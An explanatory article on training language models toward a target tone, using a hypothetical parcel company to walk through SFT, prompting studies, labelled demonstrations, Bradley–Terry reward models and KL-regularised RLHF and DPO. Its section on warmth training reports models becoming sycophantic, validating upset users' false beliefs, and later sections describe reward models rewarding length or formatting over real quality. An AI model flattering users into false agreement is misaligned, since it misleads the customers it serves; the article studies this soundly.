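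The reversal is still large. Trained writers chose the prompted models' imitations as closer in style less than a third of the time, and those of the fine-tuned models about three-quarters of the time. The result for quality is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the trained writers' odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, and a ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

The researchers measured agreement between readers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For trained writers judging quality, it rose from 0.41 with prompted models to 0.67 with fine-tuned ones. For style it fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54, although the paper reports that agreement increased. Among general readers it was much lower, rising from 0.08 to 0.12 for quality and from 0.10 to 0.26 for style. Kappa discounts the agreement expected from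 the overall split of choices, so it can be low even when most people prefer the same kind of text.

Fine-tuning also removed some of the habits that make a model's prose recognizable. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted passages, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between looking like AI and being passed over by trained writers. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none. The models learned to use fewer clichés by training on books that contained fewer of them, without annotators marking clichés as bad.

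The models' writing seems to have improved for the same reason, since the researchers picked prize-winning authors whose prose was better than GPT-4o's usual output. Training on a bad novelist's complete works would presumably have taught the models to imitate that novelist more closely but write worse.

### What the fiction study leaves open

Of the 30 models, 29 won more than half of their comparisons on style and 28 on quality. Their improvement over prompting had almost no correlation with how much of the author's writing they were trained on, which was two books for Tony Tulathimutte's model and 22 for Haruki Murakami's.

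This doesn't show that a handful of demonstrations is enough, because even two books contain hundreds of extracts. At the prices the researchers give, the cost of the cheapest model corresponds to training on about 0.9 million tokens. The researchers made one training pass over the books of four authors with large bodies of work, including Murakami, and three passes over everyone else's. The extra repetition for authors with less text may have hidden some of the benefit of having more text.

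The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning also didn't isolate the effect of the method. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens of text as prompting. The prompted passages came from three models, and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o. The researchers also had GPT-4o fix grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. That probably affected the judgements of quality more than those of style, since correcting grammar is unlikely to make a text sound like Han Kang.

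*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (January 2026) almost certainly uses the same passages and expert judgements. It has the same 28 writers, 50 authors, and sets of 150 and 90 pairs. The lists of authors used for fine-tuning also match, except that one lacks a tick beside Rachel Cusk and so marks 29 authors instead of 30. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report 131 general readers instead of 516, add interviews with 21 of the writers, and count majority votes instead of single judgements. By majority vote, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases with prompted models and the AI passage in 62% with fine-tuned ones. These figures come from another analysis of the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

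The researchers didn't train any model on comparisons, which is the study's most important gap for choosing between kinds of data. Their readers made thousands of comparisons, but only to evaluate the models. The study shows that SFT can teach a subtle style well enough to beat trained writers at a short imitation, but not whether DPO or RLHF would have done better or would have improved the fine-tuned models further. OpenAI had also almost certainly used preference training on GPT-4o before the researchers fine-tuned it, so the result applies to SFT on top of that training.

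### Demonstrations in the prompt

A company can also use demonstrations without training the model, by pasting a few warm replies into the prompt and asking for another like them. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples affect only the replies that follow them. This takes little work and is easy to undo, so it is the obvious thing to try first.

Giving a model writing samples or a style profile seems to work rather badly for imitating a particular person. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this on 50 bloggers. Qwen 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote posts from neutral summaries of each blogger's real posts. In the four conditions, it received no information about the blogger, five sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or samples alongside other people's posts to avoid imitating.

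Sawant measured the results with LUAR, a program trained to give similar codes to texts by the same author. Two sets of posts by one blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, compared with 0.626 for posts by two different bloggers. The model's imitations had a similarity of 0.484 to the target blogger's posts with no information about the blogger, and 0.508 with five sample posts, the best of the four conditions. By this measure, the imitations were less like the target's posts than a different blogger's posts were.

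The examples did have some effect. Posts imitating the same blogger were more alike than posts imitating different ones, and they were slightly closer to that blogger's writing than to another's. But most of the model's usual style remained.

Another of Sawant's measures gave a more favorable but misleading result. A second language model listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the new posts for them. Posts written from a style profile had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had only 43%. The higher score probably reflects a better fit to the checklist rather than to the blogger's style. Both the profile and the checklist came from a language model summarizing that style, so they would tend to mention the same features.

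Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six commercial models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, put three of a reviewer's texts in the prompt and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if LUAR placed it as close to the samples as texts by one author usually are. Five of the models succeeded between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews repeated about 700 whole sentences from the samples under each of two prompts, one of which explicitly told it not to copy. By comparison, different sets of reviews by the same people had 58 whole sentences in common.

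Each model also kept a recognizable style. A simple classifier correctly identified whether a review was written by a human or by one of the six models, and which one, about 87% of the time. For five of the models, reviewers whose own texts were more alike were easier to imitate. This suggests that consistent examples help in a prompt as well as in training.

These two studies both rely on LUAR, so they are less independent than they look. LUAR may also detect differences that no reader would notice or mind. In the fiction study, general readers found prompted models' imitations as close to the original as those of trained writers, but the trained writers strongly disagreed, so whether a model's own style is a problem depends on who will read it.

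How well a model imitates a writer also depends on the kind of text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used programs that judge whether two texts have the same author to test imitations of 400 ordinary writers. With five samples in the prompt, GPT-4o's imitations passed 96% of the time for business emails but only 19% for blog posts. Without any samples, the rates were 85% and 8%, which means much of the success with emails did not come from the samples. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

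A reply about a parcel is more like a business email than a blog post, and the company wants general warmth rather than one employee's voice, so prompting could well be good enough. The studies of imitation give a stronger reason for fine-tuning when the target is an individual voice, although only the fiction study compared fine-tuning with prompting directly.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT to teach warmth. Their *Nature* study tested five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version, gives the size of the training set as 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, containing 3,667 message pairs. The researchers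 had each of the model's replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned on the rewritten replies. The warmer style included expressions of empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validation of the user's feelings.

The warmth score is based on GPT-2, an older language model, and compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "The friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Normalized to a scale from 0 to 1, all five models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. The normalized curve shows when the models became warmer, but not how big the change would feel to a customer, or whether it amounts to a move from level 2 to level 3 or to level 4.

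The theory would predict this levelling off. Once a model's replies are about as warm as the demonstrations, making them warmer would raise the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that too much fine-tuning can also damage a model, and they tested the versions from after the second pass.

The warm models made more mistakes than their originals on questions with checkable answers. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task.

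| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is above that average and must refer to particular models or conditions. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief with their question, and 11.9 points when they said they were sad. Someone who is upset and wrong is therefore especially likely to get a warm reply that agrees with them. Many customers who write to a parcel company are upset, and some are wrong about where the parcel is.

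Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so it is unlikely that the training procedure or the choice of conversations caused the warm models' extra errors. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The shorter replies also show that a model can become warmer without becoming wordier.

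The most likely explanation is that SFT copies everything the demonstrations have in common, and warm writing tends to express agreement. The researchers expected this because studies of human conversation have found that people soften the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. Their rewriting may have strengthened the link, since they counted validating language as part of warmth. If a customer writes, "I'm really upset, I think you've lost my parcel", a model that has learned to validate people could answer, "I'm so sorry we've lost it", even when the parcel is at the depot.

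The company could try to weaken the link by including demonstrations that are warm and also correct the customer, such as "I'm sorry for the worry. Your parcel isn't lost, and it will reach you on Thursday." It could then test the model on the kind of message that caused the trouble. Prompting a model to be warm instead of training it wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the earlier version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted two models to be warm, without training them for it, and found similar increases in errors, though smaller and less consistent ones.

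### Labelling the level of each demonstration

The company could keep all 1,000 demonstrations and label each one, for example "warmth: 3". Keeping only the warm ones would waste the others and produce a model with a single tone. With labels, the training program lowers −log π_θ(y | x, ℓ), where ℓ is the label, and the ideal model learns a separate mixture of replies for each label. The company can then ask for level 3 and get the kind of replies that carried that label in training, or ask for level 2 without retraining.

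In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained a model called CTRL on text that began with control codes. A code might mark the text as a product review and give its star rating, and a user could then ask for a five-star or a one-star review. Some systems use special control tokens as labels, and others write the labels in ordinary words and numbers.

SteerLM, which Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to an assistant's replies. People rate some replies on several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour, and the developers train a model to predict these ratings. That model then labels a much larger set of demonstrations. SFT on these labelled demonstrations teaches the language model to write replies that fit both a prompt and a set of labels. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the rating model labels them, and the developers use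 them for another round of SFT.

Labels don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose the rating model correctly labels 80% of the warm replies, but also labels 10% of the pleasant replies and 10% of the effusive ones as warm. Of the company's 1,000 demonstrations, 370 then carry the label 3, and 320 of those are warm. An ideal model asked for level 3 would write a warm reply about 86% of the time, compared with 40% if trained on the same demonstrations without labels. Labeling errors affect the rarer levels more. If the same rating model labels another 10% of the warm replies as effusive, then 40 of the 130 replies with the label 4 are only warm.

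How closely recent models match a requested level is less clear. Labroo and colleagues found correlations that varied a lot between qualities, and they tested prompted models, not models trained on labels. Rank correlation also measures only whether outputs are in the right order, so a model whose five levels of warmth ran from slightly pleasant to rather pleasant could still get a perfect score.

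Labels can fail in other ways. A model has little to learn from at levels that few demonstrations reach, and asking for "warmth: 6" when the highest training label was 4 may have no sensible effect. Two labels can interfere with each other if the demonstrations rarely combine those qualities, much as humour and persuasiveness did for one of Labroo and colleagues' models. If the warmest demonstrations also agree with the customer most often, asking for more warmth will also produce more agreement. Because the labels are ratings, they also have the usual weaknesses of ratings.

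Someone also has to choose which level to request. SteerLM's labels include general qualities such as helpfulness, and a developer can reasonably request the maximum for these every time. But no single level of warmth suits every occasion, and a company that always requests level 3 will give every customer the same warmth unless the demonstrations at that level already adapt to the occasion.

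## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

With labelled demonstrations, someone at the company still has to choose how warm each reply should be. Comparisons can replace some of those choices, because an annotator can prefer the warmer reply for one customer and the cooler reply for another. But annotators can judge only a tiny share of the replies a model might write. A reward model can score any reply, including those no annotator has judged.

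### From choices to points

The Bradley–Terry model starts by giving each reply a positive strength, p. The chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A reply three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is easier to have it output the logarithm of the strength, r = log p. Replacing each p with e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

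P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

Suppose annotators compare replies at neighbouring levels of warmth (curt, pleasant, warm and effusive) and prefer the warmer reply 73% of the time at every step, even from warm to effusive. Each step is then worth log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1 point, so if the curt reply scores 0, the others score 1, 2 and 3. The company can test these scores on pairs it hasn't used yet. If the scores are right, annotators should prefer the warm reply to the curt one 88% of the time.

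In practice each pair of replies gets only a few judgements, often just one, so nobody can work out a percentage for every pair. Training instead fits all the scores at once by lowering this loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Here xᵢ is the message, yᵢ⁺ is the reply the annotator preferred and yᵢ⁻ is the one she rejected. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices annotators made. The SFT loss works the same way, but with tokens instead of choices.

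For example, if 73 of 100 judgements favour the warm reply over the pleasant one, the average loss is 0.69 when both replies have the same score. Scoring the warm reply 1 point higher lowers the loss to 0.58, which is about as low as it can go. A gap of 3 points raises it to 0.86, because the loss penalises the 27 judgements for the pleasant reply more heavily. If all 100 judgements had favoured the warm reply, widening the gap would always lower the loss. Lambert says developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

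To build the network, a developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The network represents the message and the reply as a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. As Liu and colleagues point out, if training changed only these weights, it would amount to logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' lists. Developers usually adjust the rest of the network too.

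Annotators see two replies side by side, but the network scores each one separately, so it can't represent circular preferences. If most people preferred warm replies to pleasant ones, effusive replies to warm ones, and pleasant replies to effusive ones, no three scores could match all three preferences.

### What the score leaves out

As on Thurstone's scale, adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so there is no natural zero, and a score of 2 doesn't mean that a reply is warm enough. Since annotators only compare replies to the same message, the constant can also differ between messages. A warm reply about a late parcel could score 2 and an equally warm one about a broken vase could score −5, and both scores would fit the comparisons.

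The gap between two scores also doesn't separate how consistently people choose one reply from how much they care about the difference. Suppose two copies of the warm reply differ only in a stray space before a full stop. Nearly everyone will choose the tidy copy, so the gap will be large, though hardly anyone will mind the space much. Whether to apologize may matter far more to people, but if 60% want an apology and 40% find it grovelling, the gap is only 0.4 points.

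Careless annotation also shrinks the gaps between scores. If half the annotators guessed, a 73% preference would fall to 61.5%, and each step of warmth would add about 0.47 points to the score instead of 1, even though the annotators' preferences hadn't changed.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument that a single Bradley–Terry score blurs together the conflicting views of people who disagree. It proposes using a small set of reward functions that jointly reproduce the split in people's judgements.

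One attempt to measure how much people care is to ask them. Llama 2's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a reply, and Touvron and colleagues used the answers to set a margin, m:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

With a margin of 3, the loss treats the gap as if it were 3 points smaller than it is, so training pushes the two scores further apart. At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the loss instead:

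−m log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

This counts one "much better" judgement, with m = 3, as three "slightly better" ones, which can reverse the result. If 73 people find the warm reply slightly better and 27 find the pleasant one much better, the pleasant reply wins by 81 to 73. Whether it should win depends on how people's preferences should be weighed, and anyone who uses this loss implicitly makes that choice.

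NVIDIA avoided such cases by cleaning its data first. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely, and another 22% that averaged to a tie. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so the increase shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but not that people agree about which replies are better.

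### When the best level is in the middle

The company's managers don't want the effusive reply to win. Suppose annotators share their taste. They still prefer pleasant to curt and warm to pleasant 73% of the time, but now they also prefer warm to effusive at the same rate.

| Reply | Scores if warmer is always better | Scores if warm is best | Scores from levels 1 to 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
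| Pleasant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effusive | 3 | 1 | anything, perhaps 3 |

The Bradley–Terry model allows the scores 0, 1, 2, 1, as long as the network can produce a score that rises with warmth and then falls. A model that multiplied warmth by a fixed weight couldn't do this. If it were trained on equal numbers of the three neighbouring pairs, where the warmer reply won 58% of the time overall, it would add about 0.31 points per level of warmth. It would then score the effusive reply highest, even though annotators preferred the warm one.

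A modern reward model is flexible enough to learn to score effusive replies correctly, but only if they appear in the comparisons. If annotators compare only replies at levels 1 to 3, the training loss is the same whether the model gives an effusive reply a score of 3, 1 or −5. The score then depends on which features the model has learned to associate with winning replies. If the winners contained more apologies and thanks than the losers, a reply full of both will probably score about 3.

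This gap in the data can easily arise by accident, because developers often collect comparisons between replies that a model wrote. The general-purpose model in the earlier example wrote warm replies 15% of the time and effusive ones 5% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs of its replies, only about 15 would compare a warm reply with an effusive one. Another 70 would compare a pleasant reply with an effusive one. An even split on those 70 would also show that the effusive reply deserves about 1 point, but a developer who discards ties, as NVIDIA did, could lose that evidence.

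The company would do better to write some effusive replies on purpose and pair them with warm ones that give the same facts. It should do this for different kinds of message, since the best level of warmth varies between them.

An ideal-point model builds the best level into the score. In its simplest form, a reply with warmth w scores

r = −k(w − w*)²,

where w* is the ideal level and k controls how quickly the score falls on either side. With k = 1 and an ideal of 3, the four replies score −4, −1, 0 and −1. Annotators should then prefer pleasant to curt 95% of the time and warm to pleasant 73% of the time. A developer who knew only those two percentages could work back to k = 1 and w* = 3, and so predict that the effusive reply would lose to the warm one without ever showing it to anyone.

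An ideal-point model can locate the ideal level only if preferences weaken as replies get closer to it and the levels are evenly spaced. If annotators preferred the warmer reply 73% of the time at both steps, the best fit would put the ideal level infinitely far away. The model would then predict 3 points for the effusive reply, just as a straight line would.

*PAL* (2024) applies this idea to reward models. Its network maps each message and reply to a point in a high-dimensional space. The score is based on the squared distance from that point to an ideal point, which the network also learns from comparisons. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models to represent people with different preferences, and PAL can fit separate rewards to individuals or groups. If annotators are split evenly between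 levels 2 and 4, PAL could in principle learn both preferences, but the company would still have to decide which customers get which level.

### Training on ratings instead

Ratings have a fixed scale, so they avoid some of these problems. Developers can train a reward model on them by minimizing the squared difference between the score it predicts and the rating people gave. Comparing ratings with pairwise comparisons fairly is hard because most datasets contain only one kind of judgement. NVIDIA's annotators gave both, first rating each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then saying which reply they preferred and how strongly.

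Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength used as a margin | 91.5 |
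| Comparisons, strength used to multiply the loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone and the best one trained on comparisons alone differ by 0.3 points, too little to favour either. Comparison models that ignored strength scored about a point lower. The researchers conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. The model trained on both formats did best, and further adjusting its weights raised its score to 94.1.

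This result is only suggestive for tone. RewardBench tests whether a model can identify correct, safe and helpful replies, so a reward model could do well on it and still give a higher score to the effusive reply about the parcel. The annotators also rated the two replies together, just before comparing them. Ratings of replies seen one at a time might have been less consistent.

When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons can therefore add the most information to ratings when replies are close in quality, as a pleasant reply and a warm one usually are.

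A reward model trained on ratings is useful for filtering demonstrations because its scores have a fixed meaning. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any message, so a developer can keep every demonstration that scores above a chosen threshold. NVIDIA's best comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a score of −10 has no defined meaning on that scale. Developers can therefore use such a model only to pick the best of several replies to the same message.

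### Separate scores for separate qualities

The NVIDIA model trained on all five ratings outputs five scores instead of one. It did slightly worse on RewardBench than the model trained on helpfulness alone, but its scores are easier to interpret. A developer can see that a reply is verbose but not complex, which a single score would not show.

To train a language model, the developer usually has to combine the scores into one again. The obvious method is a weighted sum, which treats every quality as something to maximize or minimize. If warmth has a positive weight, an effusive reply gets more credit for warmth than a warm one, however small the weight is.

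The company can instead reward closeness to a target by using −|ŵ − 3| as the warmth part of the score, where ŵ is the warmth the reward model predicts. The four replies then get −2, −1, 0 and −1, which are 0, 1, 2 and 1 with 2 subtracted from each. The annotators only have to judge how warm a reply is, and the managers choose the target. If the managers later want level 2, they can change the 3 to a 2 without collecting new data.

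Comparisons can also provide the levels of warmth if annotators choose the warmer reply instead of the better one. The score's zero point can differ between messages, so the company would need a reply of known warmth for each kind of message to mark its target on the scale.

Giving each quality its own score doesn't guarantee that the score measures only that quality. As with labelled demonstrations, a warmth score may partly measure agreement with the customer. Accuracy therefore needs its own score, preferably one based on checking the facts.

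### How well reward models judge writing

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which output one or more numbers for each reply. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two replies and writes down which is better, sometimes after reasoning in words. Researchers have tested both kinds on writing, and the results seem to conflict.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst results for scalar models. Four of them picked the better of two texts 52.7% of the time on average, barely more than guessing. The test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, written by 20 language models. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and style, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. They also removed texts with errors and pairs with large differences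 in length.

The paper's abstract contrasts this with 81.8% for generative models that reason first, but that is the best model's result in English. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, which is still an advantage, but a much smaller one.

Some of the other figures look doubtful. Two scalar models, one built for mathematics, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because someone copied a row of the table. The Chinese poetry genre probably had about 11 pairs, since nearly all its percentages are multiples of one eleventh. Ying and colleagues treat accuracies ranging from 18.2% to 81.8% as a sign of severe instability, but both of those figures are scalar models' results in that genre.

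Scalar models do much better after training on comparisons of creative writing. For LitBench, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of Reddit stories written in response to the same prompt. They used only pairs in which the story posted later had clearly more votes, and counted that story as the better one. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer pairs. The best scalar model and the best generative model each picked the better story in 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried without this training, did so in 73%.

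A single number can therefore capture quite a lot about style. The scalar models' weak results on WritingPreferenceBench are probably due more to their training data than to their design. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the LitBench models had the advantage of training on stories from the same forum as their test stories.

Newer reward models still have this problem. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), six publicly available reward models scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench and between 53% and 59% on another test of writing quality. RM-R1-14B, from the same family as the model that scored 81.8% in Ying and colleagues' evaluation, scored 65% and 59%. Li and colleagues also trained their own models, partly on people's written explanations of their preferences, and the better one scored 70% and 65%.

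These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree. If 73% of annotators prefer the warm reply to the pleasant one, even a perfect reward model will match a randomly chosen annotator only 73% of the time. LitBench's 78% may or may not be close to the limit for Reddit votes. Disagreement can explain less of the error on WritingPreferenceBench, because its annotators agreed on which text in each pair was better.

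### Whether reasoning first helps

In LitBench, the generative model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained a version to reason before giving its verdict, by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. NVIDIA found a similar effect with explanations written by people. A generative model trained on the full explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0.

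How a model learns to reason seems to affect how well it judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model that judged pairs of stories. Without training, it was right 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this only to 64.7%, while letting it reason in its own way and rewarding correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%. At every size they tested, models trained to reason this way also beat models trained to give only the answer.

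"Correct" here means agreeing with a 32-billion-parameter judge, which agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of pairs. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. More accurate judges were often worse when the researchers used them to train a language model, so a developer needs to check more than accuracy on a fixed test.

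*UniCreative* (2026) reports another good result for a generative model, which writes criteria suited to each request before comparing two texts. It reached 80.7%, against about 78% for the best scalar models, apparently on LitBench. Reasoning probably helps somewhat when a model is rewarded for good verdicts during training, but asking a capable model to think first isn't enough. On WritingPreferenceBench, general-purpose models known for reasoning did no better than the others.

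### Matching the tone to the request

In most of these tests, the reward model has to pick the better-written text. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is closer to the parcel company's problem, because the best level of each quality depends on the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale. For each reply, a language model then wrote a prompt that this reply would suit best. For example, a formal, terse reply about armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation that teenagers could follow at a safety workshop.

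| Model | Correct on pairs | Best of four chosen | Same ranking after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the replies | 70% | 49% | 16% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | — |

The two models were about equally accurate, although the second is almost 30 times as large. The last column shows how often each model ranked all four replies in the same order across three phrasings of the same request. The larger model's ranking usually changed with the phrasing. A company that used it as a judge might reward a different tone depending on whether a customer wrote "Where is my parcel?" or "Can you tell me where my parcel is?".

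When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked to score each reply separately, it got only 44% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. It probably gave both replies in many pairs the same score, which the test counts as an error.

Language models wrote both the replies and the prompts, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand, so some of the answers marked correct may be debatable. But the test is easier than real work in one way, because its prompts are written to favour one style, while a customer asking about a parcel rarely indicates how warm the answer should be.

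### Confusing tone with length and layout

The warmer parcel replies are also longer, so a reward model that only counted words would rank all four in order of warmth. If all the comparisons were like this, the loss couldn't distinguish a model that scored warmth from one that counted words, and the word counter would go on to give high scores to long replies that weren't warm.

LitBench shows how easily this happens. Before Fein and colleagues corrected for length, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. They sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small scalar model trained on 1.03 million pairs without this correction levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually chose the longer story. Training on the corrected set gave better results with less than a twentieth as many pairs. If readers do like longer stories, the correction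 also removes some real preference, but that loss seems acceptable if the resulting scores reflect more than length.

Layout can cause the same confusion. If the best answers in the training data often have bullet points because they are better organized, the reward model may learn to favour bullet points, even in an apology. Zhou and Li found that some of the generative models they tested did worse on long pieces of writing. They suspect that varied formatting and phrasing distracted the models, but they didn't test this explanation.

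Some evidence also suggests that reward models respond to more than surface style. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), paraphrasing the replies changed the accuracy of six scalar models by no more than about 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The replies in each pair differed in how well they met a particular user's requirements, so the models could judge them on more than tone. Paraphrasing may also leave length mostly unchanged, so this test may not show whether the models rely on it.

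The company can check its reward model with pairs in which the shorter reply is warmer. "So sorry for the wait! It's coming Thursday." has eight words and is much warmer than a 60-word paragraph about depot procedures. If the reward model gives the paragraph a higher warmth score, the company needs more short, warm replies and long, cool ones in its comparisons.

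## Training a language model on comparisons

A reward model only scores replies, so to make its language model warmer, the company still has to train the language model to give high-scoring replies more often. It can easily take this training too far. A model trained only to get the highest possible score would send every customer whichever reply scores best, however strange it is.

The KL penalty discourages this. For each message x, training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

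E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the model's replies, and the second is the penalty for diverging from the reference model, π_ref. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the replies the trained model writes, so it measures how much more likely those replies have become. If every reply the model now writes is twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

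Ziegler and colleagues gave the solution in 2019, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it the basis of DPO:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A reply's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula maximizes the objective because the objective can be rearranged into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model being trained and π* is the distribution the formula gives. Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

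Adding 10 to every score changes nothing because dividing by Z cancels it out, so it doesn't matter here that the reward model has no natural zero. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

### The parcel company's model

Suppose the company starts from the SFT model that copies its annotators' mixture of tones, and that every reply at the same level of warmth has the same score. The table shows what the formula gives for two of the sets of scores from the previous section.

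| Scores for levels 1 to 4 | β | Curt | Pleasant | Warm | Effusive | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | — | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2% | 18% | 48% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 93% | 3.9 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 2% | 25% | 67% | 6% | 2.8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 3.0 |

In the second row, a third of the customers of a company that wants level 3 get an effusive reply, even though the average level is 3.1. With a lower β, nearly all of them do. The share of warm replies never rises above about 49% at any β, because training multiplies the odds of warm against pleasant and the odds of effusive against warm by the same factor, e^(1/β).

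With the scores 0, 1, 2, 1, a low β helps, and 98% of replies are warm. Comparisons determine which way the model changes, but how far it changes depends on β and on which replies the annotators compared. If nobody compared effusive replies with warm ones, the reward model may well produce the first set of scores instead of the second.

The result also depends on the starting model. The general-purpose model from the earlier example writes pleasant replies 70% of the time and warm ones 15%. After training with the second set of scores and β = 1, it would write warm replies only 34% of the time, compared with 67% for the SFT model. And if the reference model never writes a kind of reply, no score can make the trained model write it, since any multiple of zero is zero. This is a good reason to follow the usual advice and begin with SFT.

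SFT doesn't protect the company from bad scores, though. Suppose training starts with the model that writes warm replies 91% of the time and replies at each other level 3% of the time. With the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and β = 0.25, it would end up writing gushing replies 64% of the time.

### How RLHF and DPO approach the solution

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible reply. RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error. The model writes a reply, and the training program calculates its net reward:

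r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

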